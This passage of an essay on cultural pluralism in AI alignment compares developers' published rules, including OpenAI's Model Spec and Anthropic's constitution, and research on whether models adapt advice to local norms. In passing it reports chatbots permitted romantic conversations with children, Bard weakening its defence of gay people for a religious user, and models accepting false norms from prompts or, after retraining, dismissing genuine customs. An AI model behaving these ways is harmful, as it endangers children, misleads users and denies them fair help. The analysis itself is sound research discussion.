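People who hold the third view would set a few limits for all users in advance and, within those limits, have the model follow the user's community as far as it can. An ethical minimum alone rules out certain replies but doesn't settle how a model should answer other requests. For example, a model could refuse to help every father who wants to beat his son and still give Indonesians advice that sounds American. Supporters of this view also distinguish helping someone live under a norm from declaring the norm right, so a model could give practical help to almost anyone without approving of the rules they live by.

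### Thin and thick morality

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer supplied the best-known vocabulary for this view in *Thick and Thin* (1994). He begins with news footage of a 1989 march in Prague, where people carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". He understood immediately that the marchers wanted honest leaders and an end to arbitrary arrests. But he thinks outsiders have much less standing to tell Czechs how to organize their health care or schools.

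For Walzer, thin morality consists of the moral demands that people from different societies can recognize in one another's protests. He expects these to be mostly prohibitions, such as rules against murder, torture and oppression. Thick morality is the full moral life of a particular society, including its ideas about marriage, work and what children owe their parents. Walzer argues that people grow up with a thick morality and discover its overlap with others when something goes badly wrong, rather than starting with the thin part and adding the rest.

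A developer therefore cannot state the thin part in neutral terms. For example, Walzer's list includes "oppression," but the mother-in-law and the daughter-in-law would probably disagree about whether their household is oppressive.

In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen and colleagues propose three tiers of control over a model. National and supranational rules set the outer bounds, organizations that provide models add their own restrictions, and users tailor the model within those limits. Kirk and her colleagues also warn against essentialism, which is treating a person as a typical member of her group. A chatbot does this if it infers a user's opinions from her country.

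In this scheme, public authorities set the outer bounds, so these can differ from country to country. Where the law lets a husband stop his wife from working, any protection for her would have to come from the model's provider. Defenders of an ethical minimum want a limit that stays the same whatever a parliament decides. A "fixed" limit can mean one set by each country's authorities or one that is the same everywhere, so people who agree that models should adapt up to a fixed limit may still disagree about this case.

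*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes three ways for a model to serve people whose values differ. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the full range of reasonable answers. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. If 80% of a community would side with the husband, such a model would side with him in about 80% of conversations. That may be useful for simulating a survey, but the answer a woman got when she wanted advice would depend on chance.

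None of these designs sets a limit by itself. The Overton version comes closest because it allows only "reasonable" answers, but somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable.

### The daughter-in-law's job again

Suppose the mother-in-law asks again how to tell her daughter-in-law not to take the job. On the middle view, the model might say that many families around her will expect her son to have the final word, that her daughter-in-law will have to live with the result, and that it would be wise to ask her daughter-in-law what she wants first. The model doesn't tell the mother-in-law that the decision is her son's or lecture her on women's rights. If she still wants a message, the model can help her explain her worries about the hours or the children in the respectful tone her family uses.

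If the daughter-in-law writes instead, the model adapts to her by looking for an arrangement that her relatives might tolerate and that lets her keep the job. If she has decided to turn the job down for the sake of peace, the model helps her do that without trying to change her mind. The child-safety benchmark's rules for Pakistan, which guide a child who is hit towards a sympathetic relative, are an example of adapting help to a local norm without endorsing it.

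The mother-in-law's message is the hard part, because a draft can put pressure on the daughter-in-law without endorsing anything. People who hold this view therefore also need to ask how much the help itself contributes to the harm. A polite note about childcare contributes little, but a script for threatening to keep the daughter-in-law from her children contributes a great deal, and a model should refuse to write it even if nothing in it supports the husband's authority.

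### What OpenAI has written

Among large developers, OpenAI has published the most detailed version of this view. Its October 2025 Model Spec opens with "red-line principles" for all uses of its models. Under these principles, nobody should use the models to facilitate severe harms, such as torture, forced labour, child abuse and persecution, or to undermine human autonomy. For products it offers directly to the public, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises easy access to safety-critical information.

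OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a statement of 6 February, applies these principles to versions of ChatGPT adapted for particular countries. OpenAI was then piloting a version for students in Estonia that used local curricula and teaching methods. Localizing ChatGPT may change its language or tone, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". When a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must state in every affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It must also identify anything added.

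The 2025 Model Spec lets legal compliance override rules that localization otherwise cannot change. In its February statement, OpenAI repeats that localization will not override its binding rules and omits the legal exception, but the promised notices make sense only if the exception still applies. If a gay teenager in a country that bans favourable portrayals of gay relationships asks whether he can expect a happy life, a version that complied with the ban might give him an incomplete answer and a notice that something is missing. That is better than silent censorship, but he still wouldn't get the missing information. OpenAI doesn't explain what it would do if a law required it to withhold safety-critical information, such as a helpline number.

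The 2025 version's default on moral questions doesn't fit either of the other two views particularly well. A model asked whether euthanasia should be legal should present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If asked about fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, it should state clearly that they are wrong. OpenAI illustrates the respectful approach with a question about jirgas, councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. It approves a reply that explains why people trust jirgas and mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with human rights standards. It rejects a reply saying that modern courts should probably replace them.

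OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, a March 2026 post, gives a reason for this restraint. If OpenAI trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Critics who call the defaults a bias make almost the same complaint about companies' authority.

However, users and developers can explicitly switch off the neutral default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model argues against it in the first person to a user who may not know about the instruction. A company could likewise build a family-advice app whose chatbot tells wives to obey their husbands, provided it stayed within the red lines and OpenAI's usage policies. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI rules out third-party customization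 that would undermine users' ability to form their own opinions. A user who asks outright for an endorsement of her community's norms may well get one, though merely naming the community shouldn't be enough.

### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec built around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency and acting with care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same. He also found that OpenAI's explanation of its highest rules now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on privacy and obeying the law.

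The new version is stricter about inferred opinions. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not adopt one based on a guess that the person wants to hear it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of someone who has told ChatGPT that he is a committed Democrat. He should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless he asks for a partisan reading.

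By this standard, Bard's treatment of the Conservative Muslim user in the 2024 experiment looks like a fault. He never asked for a religious answer, yet Bard defended gay people much less than it did for a user who gave no background. Defending one side much less changes the balance of the reply, which OpenAI says it protects, though Bard's developers might have called the difference a matter of tone.

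OpenAI also added a default about following relevant social norms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) places this under the value of care, together with attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The mother-in-law could appeal to the norm, while the daughter-in-law is plainly a person affected. The value of human agency also seems to favour the daughter-in-law, because OpenAI describes it as strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves. Whose norms are "relevant" is much less obvious when members of the same household disagree about them.

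Another addition fits the mother-in-law's case badly. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might react to consequences she has overlooked and to help her reflect, without treating a prediction of her eventual choice as a decision she has made. Its example is a person who might regret sending an angry email. This works when the user is deciding about her own life, but the mother-in-law is deciding about her daughter-in-law's. Respect for the mother-in-law's choices gives the model no reason to help her override her daughter-in-law's choices.

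Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in difficult cases. A worked example about a family dispute like this one would have been more useful than another about email.

### Anthropic and the other companies

Anthropic trains its Claude models with Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety, the method has two stages. First, the model criticizes and revises its own replies using the principles, and learns from the revisions. Then it judges which of two replies better follows the principles, and Anthropic trains it on those preferences.

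*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) lists some of the older principles, including choosing the reply that most supports equality and choosing the one most respectful of freedom of thought, conscience and religion. These two principles can conflict when a father says his faith requires his daughter to marry young.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that relies mainly on the model's character and judgement. Its few absolute prohibitions cover matters such as mass-casualty weapons and sexual material involving children, and none concerns marriage, corporal punishment or religious observance. Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and, by default, to keep its opinions on contested questions such as abortion to itself. Mowshowitz similarly contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on virtue.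 Under Anthropic's approach, Claude's response in the daughter-in-law case depends almost entirely on how it weighs the details.

Pourdavood tested how Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released before the new constitution, did this. He took 55 World Values Survey questions whose answers vary most between countries and rewrote each as a request for advice. In one, a father from a traditional family has just learned that his 19-year-old son is gay. The father's parents want him to condemn it, and his wife wants to support the son.

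He sent each request once with no background and once for each of 12 countries, with the opening "I'm writing to you from" and the country's name. When a country was named, Claude changed how it framed its advice, but its average shift in position was indistinguishable from zero for all 12, including Nigeria, Egypt and Bangladesh. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4 scored the replies, and a person who rescored 40 of them agreed closely with its scores.

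Changing the framing but not the substance is close to what OpenAI promises for localization. But the questions also covered political authority and economic values, and a supporter of the middle view would expect a model to adapt on at least some of those. Claude seems to have held fixed far more than an ethical minimum. This evidence should be read with caution, though, because Pourdavood's paper had not gone through peer review, each pairing of question and country produced a single reply, and "I'm writing to you from Egypt" gives a location but doesn't show whether the writer shares the local view. Jeripity Venkata found that the average advice of three newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did become less individualist for most of the non-Western countries that users named.

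Google and Meta have published much less on this subject. Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app mainly list types of content to avoid, such as incitement and instructions for dangerous acts. Meta's most detailed known rules are in a leaked internal document that Reuters reported on in August 2025. The document had permitted Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after the reporters asked about them. There is a strong argument for companies to publish their limits, because outsiders can't object to limits they have never seen.

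### Applying the rules to the four subjects

OpenAI's rules are specific enough to apply to the disputed cases. The table shows the results under a plain reading of the 2025 wording, assuming the default on moral questions still holds.

| Subject | What the written rules settle | What they leave to the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | A model must not help anyone persecute gay people | Whether prison for gay sex is a "fundamental" rights violation that the model should call wrong |
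| Gender roles | A model may describe a family's custom respectfully and should not rule on it unprompted | Whether a husband's veto violates his wife's rights, and how far to help a relative enforce it |
| Hitting children | A model must not assist serious abuse | Whether a legal slap counts, and whether to volunteer disagreement |
| Religious practice | A model should explain rites without ridicule and must not help with violence against people who leave a faith | What to do about threats, shunning or dress rules that relatives impose without violence |

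The rules settle the extreme cases, which few people dispute. The father's question about how hard to hit his son is probably one of these, since OpenAI says its highest rules are partly meant to stop models from causing direct physical harm to people. Most of the disputed cases are in the last column, where the outcome depends on how the model classifies the request. For example, a model will present perspectives on a law that imprisons people for gay sex if it classifies the law under "moral questions", but will call the law wrong if it classifies it under "fundamental human rights violations".

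If a user says that gay people shouldn't marry, a model following the neutral default would give a fair account of both positions. Vicsek and colleagues would object that this leaves a discriminatory belief unchallenged, and some of the Arab raters who complained of excessive neutrality would object that it fails to affirm their values.

### Who draws the limit

Critics of the middle view can say that it only shifts the dispute to who writes the list, which is usually a company in California. OpenAI writes in the March post that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and a group drawn from different departments approves the final text. The company also collects public comments, but people outside it have no vote.

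In August 2025 OpenAI checked its Model Spec against public opinion by comparing the public's rankings with those of a model instructed to apply the Spec. It found broad agreement, but acknowledged that the Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation and that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model read it. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. Pourdavood describes an earlier Anthropic project that drew up a constitution from the views of about 1,000 people, all Americans.

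The objection is correct, and it applies to every position in this debate. Rao and colleagues want models to take their ethics from the prompt and still allow a few broad values, without saying who picks them. The middle view can offer a short list, published in advance, that people can argue about item by item. Walzer's work suggests a further test: a prohibition belongs in the thin part if outsiders can recognize the complaint of the person it protects, as he recognized the signs in Prague. A boy's complaint that his father beats him easily passes. A wife's complaint that her husband won't let her work probably passes too, so the list would also prohibit the husband's veto, making it longer than OpenAI's.

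A longer list of limits is a problem for this view because each added item leaves the model less room to adapt. The items most worth adding concern marriage, sex and obedience, where communities most want to be left alone.

### Governments and locally built models

Governments have their own ideas about where the limit should be. OpenAI reports that governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us", beyond systems translated into their language. The company sells such systems, so it has an interest in reporting the demand. It names no government that asked for different answers about sexuality or family life, and adapting to Estonia's curriculum is an easy place to start. China has gone much further. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so the state defines the values there, regardless of what a user or her village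 thinks.

Locally built models fit local norms better on some sensitive subjects. In Altinisik and colleagues' study, for example, Arab raters scored Qatar's Fanar 2.0 well above GPT-5 on prohibited conduct and vice. But a government may not need to build a whole model to get a similar effect.

*NORMCRAFT* shows a way to adapt a model's answers to local norms without retraining it. The researchers trained a separate model to infer which norms apply to a situation and passed its output to the model answering the question. When asked about sunscreen, for instance, the answering model added advice on suitable clothing. They built the training examples from 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions. On a test of culturally sensitive questions, the share of replies that mentioned at least one expected norm rose from 52.4% to 76.8%. The same norm-inferring model also improved the answers of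 14 different models.

The researchers took their norms from the culture-following statements in Borah and colleagues' work, which favor local expectations over personal preferences. They checked whether the norms in the training examples were accurate and relevant, but not whether they were harmful, and replies score higher on the test when they include the expected norm. A country could attach a component like this to a foreign model and make its advice more local within days. Any fixed limit would then have to come from the foreign model, and would hold only as firmly as its original developer had trained it to.

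## Whether models hold out through ignorance, inherited defaults or deliberate training

A limit that a developer has trained into its model may survive when a government adds local norms to the model. But some judgements that look like limits may have got into the model by accident. Suppose three chatbots each tell the mother-in-law that the job is her daughter-in-law's own decision, although she has said where she lives. The first gives this answer because it wrongly estimates that most people in her community would agree. The second estimates local opinion correctly but gives everyone the same answer, because most of the text it learned from treats a wife's job as her own business. The third gives it because its developer decided that no local norm should let a husband overrule his wife about work, and trained the model to follow that rule.

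Ignorance, inherited defaults and deliberate training could all produce the same reply, but people who hold the three views judge it differently depending on its source. Nobody defends a reply based on a mistake about local opinion. The charge of bias is strongest against an inherited answer, because nobody chose it and the company would have to find reasons for it afterwards. If the company deliberately trained the answer, it can publish its reasons and critics can attack them. People who want models to adapt up to a fixed limit need trained answers, because someone has to set that limit in advance.

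Where a judgement came from doesn't show whether it is right. A model could pick up a sound rule against beating children from its training text, and a company could deliberately train a prejudice. The origin matters more for reliability. In Bhatia and colleagues' work, the choice of fine-tuning data accidentally shifted a small Llama model's stance on immigration. A judgement acquired by accident can also be lost by accident in the next version, which should worry defenders of an ethical minimum as much as it worries their critics.

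### How to tell the causes apart

A chatbot isn't holding out against a community's norm if it wrongly predicts that the community shares its view. To test for this, a researcher could ask the model what share of people in a country think a husband may decide whether his wife works, and compare the prediction with a survey. She could then ask for the model's own advice with no country named, with the country named, and with both the country and its norm accurately stated. If the prediction is wrong and the advice changes once the prompt states the norm, ignorance probably explains the earlier advice. If the prediction is accurate and the advice never changes, the model is holding out.

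To learn where the judgement came from, she would need earlier versions of the same model. A base model, which has learned from text but had no post-training, often continues a question instead of answering it, so she would have to compare the probabilities it gives to sentences such as "it is wrong for a husband to forbid his wife to work" and to their opposites.

| Cause | Prediction of local opinion | Advice after an accurate statement of the norm | Earlier copies of the model |
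|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Wrong | Moves towards the norm | Not needed |
| Inherited default | Accurate | May move, since nobody trained the model to keep its answer | Lean the same way before post-training, or start to after training on unrelated material |
| Deliberate training | Accurate | Stays the same | Change after training on examples about this subject |

A change during post-training doesn't prove intent, since the small Llama model's shifts were accidental. The best proof would come from comparing two copies of a model, one trained with examples written to make it hold out against local norms and one trained without them. Outsiders can ask any public chatbot the questions about predictions and advice, but companies that sell access to closed models seldom release the copies needed for the other tests.

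### What models get wrong about other countries

The largest test of how well models estimate the moral views of different countries found large errors. In 2024, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire as an average citizen of each of 48 countries, then compared the results with the answers of 90,802 people. The full study is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*

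The questionnaire measures six concerns on a scale from one to five: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers' example of a purity item, in an article for the Argentine newspaper La Nación, is whether the human body should be treated as a temple that houses something sacred. The models tended to overestimate how much people value care and underestimate how much they value purity. They also overestimated the overall strength of moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in Morocco and Nigeria.

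The errors don't seem to come from the choice of language or questionnaire. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the researchers also surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, and asked the models the same questions in the local languages. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. The same pattern appeared with a different questionnaire, about cooperation, that covered 63 countries. The main human sample came from the internet, so it may over-represent educated people with international connections. If such people care less about purity than their neighbours, which seems plausible, the models' real error on purity is larger than reported.

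Purity is probably the concern closest to disputes about sexuality and religious practice. A model that underestimates its importance in Morocco could ignore it when advising a Moroccan user, without objecting to her community's norms. However, the questionnaire measures general concerns, not rules of conduct. Someone can think that the body is sacred and have no opinion about whether a neighbour's wife should work.

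The researchers write in La Nación that they don't know whether newer models make the same errors. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, which tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against more than 25,000 people's ratings of 15 everyday behaviours, each in ten situations, across 90 societies. All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size on average. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the models reproduced that difference, even when prompted in Arabic.

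The models did better with kissing and flirting than with talking or reading a newspaper. The researchers suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would give models more to learn from. If that carries over to moral questions, ignorance is a better explanation for bad advice about manners than for what models say about sex. But the study doesn't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out.

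### A default that resembles the United States

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make that separation. Its benchmark, CultureLens, contains 9,261 scenarios built from descriptions of norms in 75 countries. In one, a colleague in Thailand has just presented a plan with several errors, and the question is how to give feedback. The documented norm is that Thais generally avoid direct criticism, so the fitting advice is to point out the errors indirectly.

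The researchers tested three open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B. They varied what the prompt said about the country and the norm, and two other models judged whether the resulting advice fitted the documented norm. These judges agreed with human raters about 86% of the time. The table gives the percentage of advice they judged to fit the norm.

| What the prompt added to the scenario | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
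|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| The country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| The true norm, without the country | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| The country and the true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| The country and a false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

Without added context in the prompt, the models' advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries better than those of the other 70, by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points. Of 45 pieces of unfitting advice examined for the other countries, 44 recommended a specific behaviour that conflicted with the documented one. The recommended behaviour usually followed the etiquette of a direct, punctual and egalitarian office, where a fifteen-minute delay is unprofessional and everyone's opinion counts equally regardless of age.

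Arif and colleagues also measured how naming a country in the prompt changed the long list of numbers a model turns the prompt into before writing its first word. In all three models, naming the United States changed these numbers the least of all 75 countries. The models therefore process a prompt that names no country much like one set in America.

The three models come from different companies, one of them Chinese, yet they represent the relations between countries in similar ways, which looks more like inheritance than a developer's decision. Arif and colleagues think the most likely source is the way countries are described in the text all three learned from. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found that U.S. values persist in Chinese models, using a questionnaire about moral concerns to compare models from both countries with people from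 both. A Chinese company seems to have little reason to deliberately train American values into its models, particularly when Chinese rules require core socialist values. The values could have come from English text or from training on the replies of American chatbots.

The default resembles what models have learned about America, though, which isn't quite what Americans think. In the study of everyday norms, the newer models' ratings with no society named were closest to their own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four. But when those ratings were compared with what people in the 90 societies had said, the United States ranked between fourth and twenty-fourth closest.

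### Gender roles in CultureLens

Some true norms in CultureLens differ from what a model advises by default. For countries other than the five English-speaking ones, the models followed such norms in 61 to 67% of cases when the prompt stated the norm without the country, and in 88 to 92% when it also named the country. The researchers conclude that naming the country makes an unfamiliar norm credible to the model.

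This would encourage critics who think that defaults should give way, but most of the scenarios concern etiquette. Arif and colleagues also read a sample of 22 responses per model in which the model hadn't followed a true norm stated without a country. They report that all three models called norms about gender roles outdated stereotypes, but that once the prompt named the country, the same models accepted the norms they had rejected. Their examples of acceptance, however, are gestures, namely pointing with the chin in Samoa and beckoning with the palm down in Saudi Arabia. Neither example shows that a model which called a rule about wives outdated would endorse it for a Saudi family.

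The overall figure can't show it either. If only a small share of the scenarios concerned gender roles, the models could have rejected every such norm and still followed about nine norms in ten.

Some of the rejections are also excusable, because the prompts without a country stated norms as general facts, such as that most people point with their chin. Gemma replied that this was false, and as a claim about people in general it is. Arif and colleagues infer that a user who describes her own custom without naming the country would be disbelieved about a third of the time. That may be too pessimistic, because someone who says "in my family we point with the chin" is making a narrower claim. Similarly, a model that rejects "wives should obey their husbands" as a general statement might still accept that wives in a particular village are expected to.

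### When "resistance" isn't holding out

Arif and colleagues use "resistance" to mean sticking to the real local norm when the prompt misstates it. In the last row of the table above, the prompt states a false norm, for example that Thais criticize one another directly, and a model resists if it still advises indirect feedback. This differs from holding out, where a model declines to endorse a local norm even when it is described accurately. The 42.9% for Qwen shows only that it was harder to mislead about other countries than Llama or Gemma.

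In the experiment, Llama and Gemma adopted false norms nearly as readily as true ones. When the prompt attributed a false norm to a guide to local customs, all three models resisted in no more than 7.5% of cases. When the user added a remark doubting the norm, resistance rose to 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. The mother-in-law could therefore probably get a small model to treat a custom as real just by claiming it exists, especially if she cites a source. The model's answer would then reflect her prompt rather than her community, which may never have had the custom.

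To show that the models still had the correct knowledge, the researchers stopped Llama and Gemma from reading the words of the false norm but left the rest of the prompt intact. When a model had given fitting advice from the country's name alone, this restored the fitting advice in 89% of cases for Llama and 86% for Gemma. When it hadn't, this produced fitting advice in only 14% and 26% of cases. A similar experiment could test whether a model is really holding out. If it recommends its default to a Nigerian wife, researchers could check whether it internally represents Nigerian opinion accurately even though its advice doesn't reflect that opinion.

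### How far naming the country closes the gap

Cultural prompting is a rougher version of the same test. If a model answers a survey like a Westerner, but like a Jordanian when told that it is Jordanian, it had some information about Jordan and its first answers were its default.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on ten survey questions for 107 countries and territories. The answers placed each model on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values to self-expression values, which include tolerance of different sexual orientations. The study measured the distance on this map between a model and a country's people.

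Telling GPT-4o that it was an average person from the country reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so GPT-4o had evidently learned how Jordanians answer these questions. For Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's default answers were already close to Finnish opinion, and naming the country seems to have replaced them with a caricature. Cultural prompting made no improvement or made the results worse for 19 to 29% of countries and territories, depending on the model.

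The result for Jordan is surprising because the *Proceedings* study, which also tested GPT-4o, found its estimates especially poor for the Middle East. The studies used different questions, which may explain the contrast. Sociologists have published country results for the ten survey questions for decades, so the answers may have been in the model's training data. A good score on a famous survey would then be weak evidence that a model can accurately describe what a Jordanian family expects of a daughter-in-law.

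Better prompts can close more of the gap. In March 2026, *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* repeated the test on five open models. The study used a simple prompt, "You are a citizen of" and the country's name, as well as software that repeatedly rewrites the instruction and keeps the versions that bring the answers closest to the survey. The study tuned the instruction on four fifths of the countries and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average distance from each country's people, using the tuning method that worked best overall.

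| Model | No country named | Simple prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimized prompt did better than the simple one for every model except Llama 3.3. Llama 4's distance fell from 2.01 to 0.82 without any further training, so its apparent ignorance was probably in large part a failure to use what it had learned. The software may instead have found a wording that pushed all the answers away from the Western default. That would improve results for most countries, including those left out of the tuning, without the model using any more information about them.

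A gap remained in every case, and the researchers warn that a short distance on this map doesn't guarantee appropriate replies in open conversation. Both studies also tested only prediction. In Wedgwood and colleagues' survey test, GPT-5.4 was better at predicting a country's answers than at adopting them for a user from that country.

### What post-training adds

Comparing older models with newer ones that have had more post-training can't isolate the influence developers have through post-training, because the models also differ in size, date and training text. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, for example, compares models such as GPT-2 and OPT with GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which differ in all these ways.

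All five OpenAI models on the cultural map leaned towards self-expression, including GPT-3, but they varied on the axis from traditional to secular values. GPT-3 was close to the world average, GPT-3.5-turbo was much more secular, GPT-4 was near the average again, and GPT-4-turbo leaned traditional. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5-turbo, but not GPT-3, on human feedback, and the researchers speculate that the people giving the feedback made it more secular. If so, tolerance of sexual minorities may come more from the training text, while views on divorce, abortion and religion may depend more on post-training. This is a guess based on five models whose training OpenAI has mostly kept secret.

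*AI Psychometrics* found that various early models stressed authority, loyalty and purity more than politically moderate Americans did. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports that GPT-3 models gave right-leaning answers on the same kind of questionnaire, and suggests that internet text is the cause. It describes text-davinci-002 as one of the models closest to conservatives, yet this is also the GPT-3 version that leaned towards self-expression on the cultural map. Both results can be true, because an American conservative may still hold more individualist values than most Jordanians. Evidence that a model's default is "Western" therefore doesn't establish that it is "liberal", or the reverse.

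Earlier OpenAI models overstressed purity in their own answers, but by 2024 the company's models were underestimating how much people in other countries value it. This change may not be due to post-training, because estimating what other people value is a different task from giving one's own answers. Atari, one of the researchers on the *Proceedings* study, told Dolan that the errors probably reflect both cultural biases in the training data and the way developers make chatbots appropriate for the public. The team hasn't tested either explanation.

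Researchers also disagree about how deep post-training goes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, cite earlier work for the claim that post-training mainly changes style and leaves the values learned from text largely intact. Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the stances models expressed. These findings may be compatible, because the larger of the two shifts on immigration was towards neutrality, and declining to take a side is partly a matter of style.

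Trhlik and colleagues had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which is more democratic or has a more interesting culture. The models chose either directly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video diary. In 77% of the combinations of country and question, the country's rank differed significantly between at least two of these settings. The experiment didn't cover marriage, sexuality or children, but it suggests that a researcher who uses a single questionnaire to test a model before and after post-training could mistake a change in how the model interprets the task for a change in its values.

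Training can make models keep to an answer. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on examples that corrected a false norm before giving advice. Resistance to false norms then rose from 17–41% to 85–92%, and it was just as high for countries left out of the training. Training on a country's norms without these corrections lowered resistance to 15% or less, because the models learned to follow whatever the prompt stated.

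After the corrections, the retrained models' advice fitted true norms 5 to 7 percentage points less often, and the models became less willing to follow genuine requests from people in the scenarios. Arif and colleagues warn that such a model could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of her own community. A developer who trains a model to object to fathers beating their children should expect a similar problem, because after enough examples the model might also start objecting to strict bedtimes.

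### The likely cause on each subject

Older models' responses on sexuality were probably deliberate in at least some cases. The mix of text on the internet can hardly explain ChatGPT's policy notices on homophobic statements, or GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal even to predict Libyan opinion on homosexuality. It is harder to tell whether Bard's softer replies to religious users were deliberate, since Google hasn't explained them.

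The individualist advice to wives is more likely to be an inherited default. Models can describe local gender roles fairly accurately, so ignorance is probably not the explanation. The written rules of OpenAI and Anthropic also don't clearly settle whether a husband may veto his wife's job. Yet models from three companies gave advice that favoured her independence, which is what we would expect if they had absorbed it from similar text. Bias critics therefore have a good case that nobody chose this advice. The companies could still adopt the same answer on purpose, but they would then have to defend it.

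When models reject hitting children, the cause probably depends on how serious the violence is. OpenAI's rules forbid helping with child abuse, so a refusal to tell a father how hard to hit his son is very likely trained. Disapproval of a light slap is less likely to be trained, because the rules leave open how to judge it.

Ignorance is most plausible as an explanation when the norm concerns religious practice, because models badly misjudged the importance of purity. A model that recommends therapy to a Moroccan family and never mentions prayer may simply have underestimated how much prayer matters to them. Better information would remedy this, and no side of the debate has a reason to oppose it.

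## Whether the values models keep to are universal or Western

Even if a model learned a judgement from American text, most people in the world may share it. People who call a judgement universal could mean that nearly every government has accepted it in a treaty, that people nearly everywhere hold it, or that members of any culture would have good reason to accept it. Judgements often meet some of these standards but not others.

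Tajikistan joined the United Nations' *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women* in 1993 and banned all corporal punishment of children in 2024. Yet in the World Values Survey, only 23% of respondents in Tajikistan said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 91% in New Zealand (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025, *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*). If a chatbot tells a Tajikistani husband never to hit his wife, it applies a standard that his government has accepted but most respondents in his country did not endorse. His wife has an obvious reason to want that standard, and he would too if he were the one at risk.

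Each test of whether a value is universal can mislead. Governments sometimes join treaties under pressure or with no plan to carry them out. A survey about wife-beating counts the husband's and the wife's answers equally, although only the wife would be beaten. Asking what anyone could accept avoids both problems, but whoever applies that test has to decide which objections are reasonable.

### Testing five models against four charters

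Zhou and colleagues asked whether a model that resembles Western societies less also violates human rights more. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama-3, Alibaba's Qwen, and BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results describe past models. The questions came from the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey and covered subjects from gender stereotypes and religion to corruption and immigration. Each prompt gave a question and its possible answers, then ended with "my answer would be". It named no country, so the answers show the models' default values.

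The researchers measured closeness to WEIRD societies in three steps:

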